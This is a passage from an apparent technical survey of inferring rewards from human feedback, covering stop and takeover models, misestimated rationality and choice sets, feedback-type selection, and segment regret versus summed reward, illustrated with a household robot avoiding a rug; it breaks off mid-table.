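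Of the stop models, the hazard model best fits the evidence, because in both the model and the evidence the person responds to a history and not to a plan. Suppose a robot hovers in place on a task that gives reward only at the end, with a discount factor of 0.99. Each wasted step loses just 1% of the state's value, so no single action looks bad, but after 50 steps the mistakes add up to half the value. A hazard model with ρ near 1 would predict a stop at about that point. Baur and colleagues used a ρ of 0.1 in their simulations. With that setting, the accumulated total in a stall never exceeds 1.11 times a single step's mistake, so their simulated people behave much like the supervisors that Teegavarapu and colleagues' data count against. With ρ at exactly 1, the person would stay just as likely to stop the robot long after it had started making progress again.

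Applied literally, the two-option model can't explain these takeovers. A stalled robot does no worse than one that stands still, so nobody would have a reason to switch it off. People take over a stalled robot because they can do the job themselves. A stop button doesn't offer that alternative, so the result may not carry over to emergency stops. Eight people helping a simulated robot learn could also safely wait to see whether it recovered, but someone watching a real robot approach a glass jar can't. Anticipation remains the more plausible explanation in that case, although none of these studies measured it.

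The takeovers were often poor examples. The participants' actions were worse than both the reference policy's actions and full human demonstrations. The robot also tended to end up with a different solution from the one people had shown it, such as grasping an object from the other side. Treating each takeover as a near-optimal demonstration would therefore mislead the robot.

Teegavarapu and colleagues instead use takeovers to guide the robot's exploration. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a reward bonus for each action the person takes while in control. An earlier method, RLIF, by contrast gives a negative reward to the states just before a takeover. Both methods must tie the signal to the right part of the behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a state includes the rewards that follow it, so Q-OIL's bonus would spread back to the mistake that prompted the takeover, and the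 robot would learn to repeat it. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two value estimates. The robot uses the first, which includes only the task reward, to estimate future value. It uses the second, which adds the bonus for the current step, to improve its policy.

With four people supervising two simulated tasks, Q-OIL outperformed the other methods, while RLIF failed to learn within the time allowed. On a real robot arm with one supervisor, Q-OIL achieved 10–50% higher success rates on three tasks, with almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained model that controls two arms. The robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 attempts, compared with 0% for the strongest alternative, and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of ten attempts, compared with 30%. In all these experiments, the designers supplied the task reward, so Q-OIL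 did not have to infer from a takeover what the person wanted.

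## 2020 to 2023: when the assumed options or error rate are wrong

A stop can support opposite conclusions about the rug, depending on what the robot assumes the owner could have done instead and how carefully it assumes they chose. Every other kind of feedback depends on the same two assumptions, which enter the likelihood as the choice set and the rationality coefficient β. From 2020 on, researchers measured what happens when these assumptions are wrong. Some errors only leave the robot unsure of the reward, but others make it confident in the wrong one.

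### A default error rate

Most earlier work either left β out of the formula, which is the same as setting it to 1, or used one value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated β in a calibration phase, where they gave the person a reward function and asked for feedback as if it were the person's own. Because the reward is known, β is the only unknown in the Boltzmann rule, and the robot picks the value that makes the person's answers most probable.

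The first test used simulated people in 10 × 10 grids, where each cell's colour determined its reward. The robot estimated β from four known reward functions, with five answers for each, and then inferred an unknown reward from five more answers. When the simulated person made many mistakes, this robot lost much less reward than one that assumed β = 1, and did about as well as one that knew the true β. When the person was more reliable than β = 1 implies, assuming β = 1 did little harm.

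The rug shows why the two errors differ. Suppose the true penalty is 3. An owner with a β of 0.1 picks path B over path A about 60% of the time, so six times in ten comparisons. A faultless owner picks B all ten times. Starting from equal belief in the three penalties, the robot reaches these conclusions:

| Owner's choices | β the robot assumes | Belief in p = 0, 3, 6 | Path the robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
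| B six times, A four times | 0.1 (correct) | 0.28, 0.43, 0.29 | B |
| B six times, A four times | 1 (too high) | 0.95, 0.05, 0.00 | A |
| B ten times | 1 (too low) | 0.00, 0.45, 0.55 | B |
| B ten times | 0.1 (far too low) | 0.01, 0.12, 0.87 | B |

In the second row, the robot is almost certain that the owner doesn't mind the rug, although the owner avoided it in most of the comparisons. If β were really 1, an owner with a penalty of 3 would hardly ever pick A, so the four slips outweigh the six correct choices.

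The general argument is short. Suppose the person picks an option c that is worse than the best one by D under the true reward r*. The denominator of the Boltzmann rule includes the best option, so

$$P(c \mid r^*, C) \le \frac{\exp(\beta\, U(c))}{\exp(\beta\, U_{\max})} = \exp(-\beta D).$$

The likelihood of the true reward therefore shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises, and a single mistake can nearly rule it out. If the person instead picks the best option, no other option is more probable under the true reward, so its likelihood is at least 1/|C| at any β, where |C| is the number of options. One correct choice can therefore count against the true reward by a factor of at most |C|.

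Ghosal and colleagues prove the first inequality. They also state, wrongly, that if the person is faultless, the true reward is always among the most likely ones, whatever β the robot assumes. Their proof leaves out the denominator. If an owner whose penalty is 3 picks B, that choice makes a penalty of 6 more likely than 3 at every finite β above 0, because B's advantage is larger when the penalty is 6. After ten choices, the robot takes the right path but greatly overestimates the penalty, as the last row of the table shows.

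Similarly, in their simulations, underestimating β hardly affected the robot's behaviour but made its reward estimates less accurate. Those estimates matter if the room changes. Suppose the only way round the rug now takes 12 moves and returns −2. The robot in the last row would go round, but the owner would prefer it to cross the rug, which returns 0. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side when β is uncertain, which is sensible as long as the robot will face trade-offs like the ones it learned from.

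### Systematic mistakes

People's mistakes can be systematic as well as random, so Ghosal and colleagues also simulated three biases. A myopic person gives too little weight to later rewards, a person with an extremal bias pays too much attention to the most intense moments, and an optimist overrates the chance of good outcomes. The simulated people applied the Boltzmann rule to their distorted values, so no β describes them correctly.

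Estimating β still helped with myopic and extremal demonstrations. When the simulated person had both biases, the normalised regret, which is the share of achievable reward that the robot lost, was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the estimated β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. Estimating β didn't help with optimism. The best-fitting β varied from one reward function to another, so a value estimated in the calibration phase didn't suit the real task. When the optimism was extreme, the Boltzmann rule couldn't reproduce the behaviour well under any reward function.

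With extreme myopia, the problem was instead that almost every candidate reward explained the demonstrations equally well, even though the model fitted the behaviour well and the estimated β was consistent. A good fit therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot can recover what the person wants.

The researchers then studied seven people. Each participant saw how many points every colour was worth and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The demonstrations were deliberately hard, because the agent moved six times a second and kept sliding in the same direction unless the participant pressed a key. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps each trajectory spent on each colour. The researchers tested each reward function with a β estimated from the other four.

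The estimated β worked better than the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes anyway. The improvement was clearest when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). This supports using a separate β for each kind, although the researchers had designed the study so that the two kinds differed in difficulty. The participants were also pursuing a reward displayed on the screen. When people give feedback about their own preferences, there is no known reward to calibrate against, and Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to estimate β then.

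### Options the person never had

A robot can also be wrong about what the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. If the robot assumes that the shopper also considered a cheaper bag with more peanuts, it concludes that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

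Take again the day when a delivery blocks the way round the rug and the owner, whose penalty is 3, walks across it. With β at 0.5 and equal initial beliefs, what the robot learns depends on the options it thinks the owner had:

| Options the robot assumes | Belief in p = 0, 3, 6 | Path once the way round is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Path A only | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | B |
| Path A, standing still (correct) | 0.64, 0.33, 0.03 | B |
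| Path A, standing still, path B | 0.86, 0.13, 0.01 | A |

If the robot doesn't know about the delivery, it takes a forced choice for a preference and walks across the rug the next day.

Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by how the robot's assumed set compares with the person's real one, and by whether the person could choose the best option in either set. They leave out cases in which the person does something outside the robot's assumed set, because the robot can then detect its mistake and fall back on safe behaviour. They simulated 24 cases of each error in four gridworlds containing lava. A simulated person always demonstrated the best trajectory available to them. The researchers measured regret by comparing the resulting robot with one that knew the real set, so a negative regret means that the wrong set happened to help.

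| Robot's set compared with the person's | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so a wrong set usually didn't affect how well the robot behaved. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. This can happen when the robot's set contains nothing worse than what the person chose. For example, a person might have only two routes, both bad, and pick the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's set omits the rejected route and includes shorter routes with less lava, the robot infers that the person likes lava and long walks. If the robot's set only adds options, it still contains whatever the person rejected, so the demonstration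 can't look like the worst possible choice.

A theorem in the paper explains why the values 0.04 and −0.04 differ only in sign. If a person would pick the same option from either of two sets, the regret from assuming the first set when the second is real is equal and opposite to the regret from the reverse mistake. The expected regret is therefore zero if the two mistakes are equally likely. In practice, one mistake is probably more common than the other, because designers often assume that the person could have shown any trajectory the robot can perform.

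Freedman and colleagues tested a more realistic error by simulating a person who considers only routes that end at the goal, since people tend to think of a goal as the place to finish. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava but did not end at the goal. This one extra route produced a regret of 0.67.

### Should the robot assume more options or fewer?

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set, because that makes the disastrous error in the last row less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend a small one. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee but can't keep the cup level, so even their best demonstration spills some. A robot that assumes the person could have shown any trajectory learns to spill coffee.

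The argument assumes that the person chooses without error and that no options tie, so each option in the robot's set adds one inequality that the reward must satisfy. If the set includes an option the person never had, its inequality can rule out the true reward and leave the robot certain of a wrong one. If an option is missing, the robot only loses an inequality, which never rules out the true reward. At worst, the set contains only the demonstration, and the robot learns nothing.

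The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. The disasters happen only when the assumed set both leaves out options the person rejected and includes better ones they never had. Enlarging the set addresses the first error, and shrinking it addresses the second. The safest set would contain only things the person could have done and chose not to do.

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that assuming too many options makes the robot overconfident, but in the simulations by Freedman and colleagues, adding options usually made it less confident. The proof assumes an infinite β, where extra options can only rule rewards out. At a finite β, they can also spread the robot's belief more evenly across rewards. Suppose a second detour, on the other side of the rug, also returns 4. At β = 0.5, the owner's choice of B then gives beliefs of 0.18, 0.40 and 0.42, compared with 0.13, 0.41 and 0.46 without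 the second detour. The robot is less certain because an owner who dislikes the rug has two good routes and is less likely to take any particular one.

Waiting for people to reveal their options takes too long, since they try to give good demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a person with a β of 5 can either tilt the cup or turn it right over, there is at most a 29% chance of seeing the worse option in 50 demonstrations. Their algorithm therefore invents alternatives that are similar to the demonstration or simpler. It adds random disturbances to the trajectory, and it looks for similar trajectories that need less joystick input:

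$$U^* = \arg\min_U \lVert \xi - g(U) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert U \rVert_1^2.$$

Here ξ is the demonstration, U is a sequence of joystick inputs, g(U) is the trajectory those inputs produce, and λ sets how heavily the algorithm penalises input. A variant penalises changes from one input to the next, because holding the joystick steady is easier than constantly adjusting it. In the coffee example, these alternatives spill more than the demonstration did, so the robot infers that the person wants the cup upright.

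In a study with a real robot arm, ten students each gave three to five demonstrations of three tasks. The researchers had made perfect demonstrations impossible, for example by linking the arm's movement to the tilt of the cup. The algorithm recovered the intended reward more accurately than either a robot that assumed any trajectory was possible or one that considered only random disturbances. Participants also preferred it. But the study could not show what is lost by underestimating people, because no participant could demonstrate the task properly. An expert's demonstration contains more information about the reward, and a robot that assumes a small choice set discards some of it.

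### When the person also chooses the kind of feedback

The missing option may belong to another kind of feedback, as when an owner presses stop instead of pushing the robot. The meta-choice formula of Jeon and colleagues covers only the choice between kinds. The likelihood of the whole label multiplies that probability by the probability of the particular option c* within the chosen kind:

$$P(c^* \mid r) = P(\mathcal{C}_i \mid r) \cdot P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}_i).$$

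The first factor depends on β₀, which measures how reliably the person picks a kind of feedback, and the second depends on βᵢ, which measures how reliably they use it. Two coefficients can describe someone who knows that a push would be best but finds the arm too heavy to push accurately.

Take again the owner who stops the robot after its first move on path A but could have pushed it onto path B. With β at 0.5 within each kind of feedback, the robot's beliefs depend heavily on β₀:

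| β₀ the robot assumes | Belief in p = 0, 3, 6 after the stop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02, 0.28, 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.18, 0.32, 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

At β₀ = 0, the robot learns nothing from the fact that the owner didn't push it. At β₀ = 2, it is sure that an owner who minded it walking across the rug would have pushed it onto path B, so it infers that the owner most likely didn't mind and pressed the button by mistake. If the owner did mind and just reached for the nearest control, the robot has learned the opposite of what they wanted.

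Jeon and colleagues tested the meta-choice in a lava gridworld. The more reliably the simulated person chose between the two kinds of feedback, the more it helped to take the unused kind into account. The researchers also gave the robot wrong values of β₀, from 0 to 10. If the person's true β₀ was 2.5 or more, a wrong value had little effect on the robot's beliefs. As with β, the serious harm came from overestimating how reliably the person chose, in this case when the person picked between kinds at random.

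### Which kind of feedback to ask for

If the robot decides which kind of feedback to request, the person has no meta-choice to make. Jeon and colleagues propose requesting the kind with the highest expected information gain:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \; \mathbb{E}_{r,\, c}\left[ \log \frac{P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}_i)}{P(c \mid \mathcal{C}_i)} \right].$$

The numerator is the probability of answer c if r is the true reward, and the denominator averages that probability over the robot's current beliefs about the reward. The gain is high when each reward makes one answer very likely and that answer differs between rewards. A designer can also subtract a penalty for the person's time.

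They tried this with demonstrations and comparisons from a simulated person who made no errors. Demonstrations ruled out the most candidate rewards at first but soon ruled out few more, while comparisons were slower but eventually narrowed the candidates further. Choosing between the two gave lower regret than demonstrations alone and took fewer rounds than comparisons alone. This supported the order that Ibarz and colleagues had fixed by hand for Atari games, with demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards.

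Ghosal and colleagues found that the best type of feedback also depends on how often the person errs. Even with the same β for both types, demonstrations were more informative when β was high (few errors) and comparisons were more informative when it was low. A faultless demonstration shows that one trajectory is at least as good as all the others, so it is as informative as many comparisons. But an error-prone demonstrator can go wrong in thousands of ways, most of which reveal almost nothing about the reward.

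For example, suppose the owner can demonstrate path A, path B or any of 18 aimless walks, each of which avoids the rug and has a return of −6. At β = 0.1, the owner demonstrates an aimless walk about 75% of the time if the penalty is 0 and 83% if it is 6, so the robot learns little from seeing one. The expected information gain from a demonstration is 0.013 bits. A comparison of A with B excludes the aimless walks, and its expected gain is three times as large, at 0.040 bits. At β = 2, the owner almost never picks an aimless walk, and the demonstration and the comparison each have an expected gain of 0.87 bits.

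Demonstrations become more informative than comparisons when there are more things to learn about. Ghosal and colleagues show this in a toy model with several possible rewards, each of which makes a different group of options matter. Each comparison covers only one group, and if that group is irrelevant to the person, they answer at random. A reliable demonstrator picks an option from the group that matters.

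A wrong β can therefore make the robot request the wrong kind of feedback as well as misinterpret the answer. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons. Using the correct values to choose the request mattered most, because a robot that assumed 1 for all three underestimated how reliable comparisons were. In another, the robot assumed 10 for every kind of feedback, although the true values were between 0.1 and 1. Using the correct values to interpret the answers then mattered more, because the robot greatly overestimated their reliability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that people become less reliable as they tire, so a robot might do better to change the kind of feedback it requests during a session.

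Expected information gain also depends on the robot's current beliefs, which may be wrong. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the feedback that guarantees the largest reduction in worst-case error, whatever the answer is. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) instead gives every feature of a trajectory its own β in each comparison. The robot sets these values before it asks, using 0 for any feature it assumes the person will ignore. If the person does pay attention to that feature, the robot will attribute their choice to something else.

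### Estimating reliability without a calibration phase

β and the size of the rewards have the same effect on choices, so the robot needs something of known value to tell them apart. The rug robot has one, because it knows that each move costs 1. The owner's choices between a six-move and an eight-move detour would reveal β without any questions about the rug. Money can play the same role. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) estimates a separate β for each person by maximum likelihood from preferences that include payments.

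Without such a yardstick, the robot can only compare people's β values, and only if it assumes that they want the same thing. If one owner picks B over A 88% of the time and another picks it 60% of the time, the first owner's β is about five times the second's, provided both have the same rug penalty.

*PEBS* (2026) addresses a related problem in training language models, where raters use the rating scale differently. Pooling their answers mixes these differences up with the reward. The method estimates a separate scale and offset for each rater and pulls the estimates towards those of the group, which stops a rater with few labels from getting an extreme value. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) groups labels by the values they reflect and learns a temperature, the inverse of β, for each group. The rewards also depend on the group, so a high temperature doesn't necessarily mean that the group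 is careless.

The problem is worse if β varies from one comparison to the next. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes two reasons why people might split evenly between two answers from a language model. The answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious flaw that is hard to notice. Xing models the log odds of a choice as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

where Δ is the difference in reward that the person would see after careful thought, β is how much attention they give to this comparison, and η is a habitual leaning, for example towards whichever answer comes first. If β is the same everywhere and η is zero, the estimated rewards are correct up to scale. If β can differ between comparisons, any reward function that ranks each pair the way the majority does can explain the data perfectly. If η is also unknown, any reward function at all can do so.

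More data doesn't fix this, and a standard Bradley–Terry fit can even get the ranking wrong. Suppose answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. People easily notice the difference between B and C but pay little attention to the other pairs, so the log odds of choosing the better answer are 5ε for B versus C and only ε for the other two pairs, where ε is small. The majority is right about every pair. But with C's score set to 0, the best fit gives A about 2.7ε and B about 3.3ε, so it ranks B first because B's large margin over C raises its score above A's.

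Uneven attention can produce cycles in the log odds that no set of scores can reproduce. Xing looked for them in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. Among 15,001 votes on 32 models, the cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The effect is statistically significant but small, and uneven attention may not be the cause, because pooling people with different tastes can also create cycles.

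Separating attention from reward therefore takes information from outside the comparisons. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, get it from a language model, which estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice. They then set

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-k(\theta - D))},$$

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k determines how sharply it falls. A choice that looks biased gets a β near 0 and has little effect on the learned reward.

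They tested this on questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases. Each training pair contained a correct answer and a biased one, and the simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before training, the model answered 42.4% of test questions correctly. Training with a fixed β reduced this to less than 2%, while training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6%.

The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. Correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-β model for the 21 biases where the judge's accuracy was above 85%, but by at most one point for the four where it was below 55%. In these pairs, however, a judge that recognises the biased answer has in effect identified the correct one, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from a better model of human error or from a second source of correct labels.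 The method also needed calibration. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples per bias to correct the judge's systematic errors, and they chose k and θ on validation data with known answers.

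## What a segment is worth: summed reward or regret, 2017 to 2026

A feedback model with the right choice set and the right β can still score the options wrongly. The grounding function identifies which behaviour the person picked, but not what they valued in it. Since 2017, most methods have followed Christiano and colleagues in scoring a segment by the sum of its rewards.

Two segments from the rug robot example, with a rug penalty of 3, show what this leaves out. In segment P, the robot makes the first two moves of path B, which goes around the rug. In segment Q, it takes one step away from the goal and one step back. Both segments sum to −2, so the model predicts that the owner is equally likely to pick either. But most owners would presumably prefer P, because it brings the robot closer to the goal, while Q returns it to where it started.

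In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) use examples to argue against summed reward, which they call partial return. In one example, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the car hits it. In the second, a car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's total, so summed reward favours the car that is about to crash. They argue that people also consider where a segment starts, where it leads and whether the decisions in it were good.

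### Segment regret

Their alternative keeps the Bradley–Terry form and changes only the score. Let V*(s) be the expected return from state s if the robot acts optimally from there. When actions have predictable outcomes, the regret of a segment σ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

The first term is the best return the robot could have had from the start of the segment. The bracket is what it collected plus the best it can still get. An optimal segment has a regret of 0, and any mistake makes the regret positive. People should prefer the segment with less regret:

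$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1))\big)}.$$

For the two clips, the calculation is:

| Segment | Best return from the start | Reward in the segment | Best return from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (first two moves of path B) | 4 | −2 | 6 | 0 |
| Q (one step away and back) | 4 | −2 | 4 | 2 |

At β = 0.5, the owner prefers P with probability 0.73.

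The robot also learns something about the rug from that choice, although it doesn't touch the rug in either segment. If the owner didn't mind the rug, the straight path would be best, and setting off on the detour would waste two moves, just as Q does. Both segments would then have a regret of 2, and the owner would have no preference between them. So if the robot starts out considering rug penalties of 0, 3 and 6 equally likely and the owner picks P, the probability it assigns to a harmless rug drops from 0.33 to 0.25. Under summed reward, that probability would stay at 0.33.

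The two models give the same preference between complete runs from the same start if outcomes are predictable. Path A's regret is 4 and path B's is 0, and their returns also differ by 4.

Random outcomes require a different formula. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that can either play safe and get 0 or gamble, with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. If the prize is 11, gambling is worth 0.5 on average and is the better decision. By the formula above, though, a losing gamble has a regret of 10.5 and a winning one has a regret of −10.5. To remove the luck, they score each action by its expected return:

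$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big).$$

The regret of gambling is now 0 whether it wins or loses, and the regret of playing safe is 0.5. Each term in the sum measures a mistake in the same way as Baur and colleagues' model of stops.

The second formula assumes that people judge decisions and ignore luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the interface presents the question. They suggest using the first formula for people who judge outcomes, even in a random environment.

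### What unlimited preferences would reveal

Suppose people followed one of these models exactly and compared every pair of segments of a given length as often as we liked. Knox and colleagues call the model identifiable if every reward function that best fits these comparisons has the same optimal policies as the true one, so that a robot could work out from them how to behave.

They prove that the regret model is identifiable. Regret is never below 0, and only optimal segments reach 0, so the segments that no other segment beats are the optimal ones. Together, these segments show which actions are optimal in every state. Any reward function that reproduces the preferences must rank the same segments highest, so it has the same optimal policies. The proof also holds for people who make mistakes, as long as they pick the segment with less regret more than half the time.

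Summed reward doesn't have this guarantee. In the gamble, a person who judges by the sum and makes no errors prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing. They have the same preferences whether the prize is 9 or 11, but gambling is worthwhile only if the prize is above 10. If the person makes Boltzmann errors, their error rate can reveal the size of the prize, just as the owner's lapses revealed the size of the rug penalty. Knox and colleagues don't want to depend on errors having such a specific structure.

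Even with errors, the robot can't learn from preferences between segments of equal length whether each move's reward is −1 or +1, because a constant added to every step's reward cancels out in the comparison. If the reward is +1, the robot would do best to wander forever and never reach the goal.

A third gap affects segments of a single step. The discount factor doesn't change their summed reward, so researchers can't infer from the preferences how much later rewards matter. Single-step segments are usual for language models, where researchers treat a whole answer as one step.

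These results are for ideal data, but Knox and colleagues also compared the models on limited data in 100 randomly generated grids. Each model learned from simulated preferences that followed its own assumptions. With 30 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour in 83 grids and summed reward in 73. With 3,000, the figures were 96 and 91. In another test, with ten grids where some cells gave a reward of 1,000 or −50 with equal probability, the regret model succeeded in all ten and summed reward in none.

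But these comparisons favour each model by giving it labels that match its assumptions. When Knox and colleagues swapped the labels, the summed-reward model learned better from regret-based preferences than the regret model did from sum-based ones. So if we don't know how people judge segments, the regret model may be the riskier assumption.

### How people judged delivery routes

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught 143 people recruited online a game in which a van makes a delivery on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50. Each move costs $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, and some cells contain a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that costs $1. Participants practised driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers excluded 58 people who did badly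 on a comprehension test and 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

Where a segment led clearly mattered. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more (rank correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001). The regret model also predicted held-out preferences better than summed reward did. In the table below, a lower loss is better, and the last column converts the loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer:

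| Model | Mean loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Segment regret | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Start value, summed reward and end value, each with its own weight | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Regret predicts answers better than summed reward, but none of these models predicts individual answers well. The model in the last row includes the other two as special cases, so its fitted weights show what people paid attention to. With the weight on summed reward set to 1, the weight on the end value was 0.94 and the weight on the start value was −0.53. These two weights would be 1 and −1 under the regret model, and both would be 0 under summed reward. People therefore cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about what it earned on the way, but they gave its starting point only about half the weight that the regret model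 gives it. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, didn't improve any of the predictions.

Knox and colleagues then learned reward functions from the preferences. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With fewer, the regret model did so more often.

Summed reward did this well only because the data included extra pairs in which one segment ended early. Those pairs let the robot work out the constant, which it can't learn from segments of equal length. Without them, summed reward scored −12.7 on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is optimal, while the regret model scored 0.999.

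The advantage of regret was less clear on new maps. Knox and colleagues tested the learned reward functions on 100 other maps with the same payoffs and found no significant difference between the models (p > 0.2). This matters because transfer is the usual reason for learning a reward instead of copying behaviour. The identifiability theorem doesn't guarantee transfer either, since it covers only optimal behaviour in the environment where people gave their preferences.

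### What the person has to know

The regret model assumes that people know roughly what the best behaviour would have been. The delivery game was designed to make that hard, and regret still predicted people's preferences better than summed reward did. But participants had practised in a small world with rules they understood, and someone judging a complicated robot may have no idea what optimal behaviour looks like.

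Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, raise this objection and propose a model between the two. Their person adds up the rewards in the segment and then imagines the robot carrying on in the same way:

$$U(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r(s_k, a_k) + \gamma^{L-1} Q^{\pi}(s_L, a_L).$$

Here L is the segment's length and π is the policy the person is watching. The last term covers the final action and everything the person expects to follow it.

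The owner's expectations can change the prediction a lot. If they expect the robot in P to continue round the rug, P has a utility of 4, ignoring discounting. If they also expect the robot in Q to set off along path B, Q has a utility of 2, and the probability of preferring P is 0.73, as in the regret model. If they instead expect it to dither for four more moves and then stop, Q has a utility of −6 and the probability rises to 0.99. It seems plausible that people extrapolate like this, but Assmus and colleagues used simulated preferences in their robotics experiments, so they didn't test whether people do.

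*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) goes further by allowing the person's estimate of the future to be wrong. In its model, people compare segments by their "bootstrapped returns", meaning the summed reward plus the value the person assigns to the final state. The robot therefore has to separate what people want from what they believe.

Suppose, for example, that the rug penalty is 3 but the owner wrongly thinks the detour is blocked further along. They would expect at best 0 after either segment, because the robot would have to cross the rug or give up, so they would have no preference between P and Q. A robot that assumes the owner knows the detour is clear would expect this indifference only if the rug penalty were 0. It would therefore take the indifference as evidence that the owner doesn't mind the rug.

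### Picking the best part of a run

The same ambiguity affects credit assignment, Jeon and colleagues' hypothetical form of feedback in which a person picks the fixed-length segment with the most reward. If the person instead picks the segment where the robot acted best, we can't infer from the same choice that the segment has the most reward.

Suppose the owner watches path B with a rug penalty of 3 and picks the best of its five pairs of consecutive moves. The rewards in the last pair, which includes the goal, sum to 8, while those in each other pair sum to −2. With β at 0.5, the summed-reward model predicts that the owner picks the last pair with probability 0.97. Every move on path B is optimal, so no pair has any regret, and the regret model gives each a probability of 0.20.

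If the owner does pick the last pair, a robot that assumes summed reward learns that the goal is valuable. If the goal were worth nothing, all five pairs would sum to −2 and the probability of that pick would be only 0.20. A robot that assumes regret learns nothing about the goal, because the probability is 0.20 in both cases. (If the goal is worthless, every move is equally wasteful.)

But it can learn about the rug. Suppose path B turns aside on its first move. An owner who doesn't mind the rug would see that turn as the robot's one mistake and would pick the opening pair with probability 0.08, while an owner whose rug penalty is 3 would pick it with probability 0.20. Picking the opening pair is therefore evidence that the owner wanted the detour. Under summed reward, the rug penalty doesn't affect these probabilities because path B never touches the rug.

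The label identifies only the top segment and does not rank the others. Before collecting such labels, a designer would have to decide whether to ask people where the robot earned the most reward or where it made the best decisions.

### Reasons to keep summed reward

The main argument for summed reward is that it's easy to compute. Regret is harder because it depends on V*, which changes every time the robot revises its estimate of the reward, so in principle the robot has to solve a new planning problem at every update. Inverse reinforcement learning started with the same difficulty, and Knox and colleagues expect shortcuts like the ones developed there to work for regret.

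Their own shortcut was to prepare a collection of policies in advance, 70 for the delivery task, and record the reward features each policy would accumulate from every state. They could then approximate V* for any candidate reward as roughly the best value among these policies. This was still slower than using summed reward. The training loss also fluctuated, so they kept the reward function with the lowest loss instead of the final one. A larger task would need a collection that includes reasonably good policies for rewards not yet learned.

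A designer can also avoid much of the disagreement by showing people complete runs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this because summed reward matches human judgments poorly on short segments. But a preference between two long runs gives little information about which step made the difference.

For language models, the choice between summed reward and regret often doesn't matter yet. If an answer counts as a single decision, the two largely coincide, and the most common fine-tuning method can be derived from either. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) describe the situation this way in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* and expect the difference to matter more when models learn from longer sequences of decisions.

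### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest another way to keep a convenient model, which is to get people to answer as it assumes. They tried three interventions in the delivery game. The first displayed each segment's summed reward or regret next to the clip, which isn't possible in practice because it requires already having the reward function. The second taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and use it to choose. The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for summed reward) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

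The table shows how often the intended model, in a version that makes no errors, predicted people's answers:

| Intervention | People per group | Summed reward: control → intervention | Regret: control → intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39–43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
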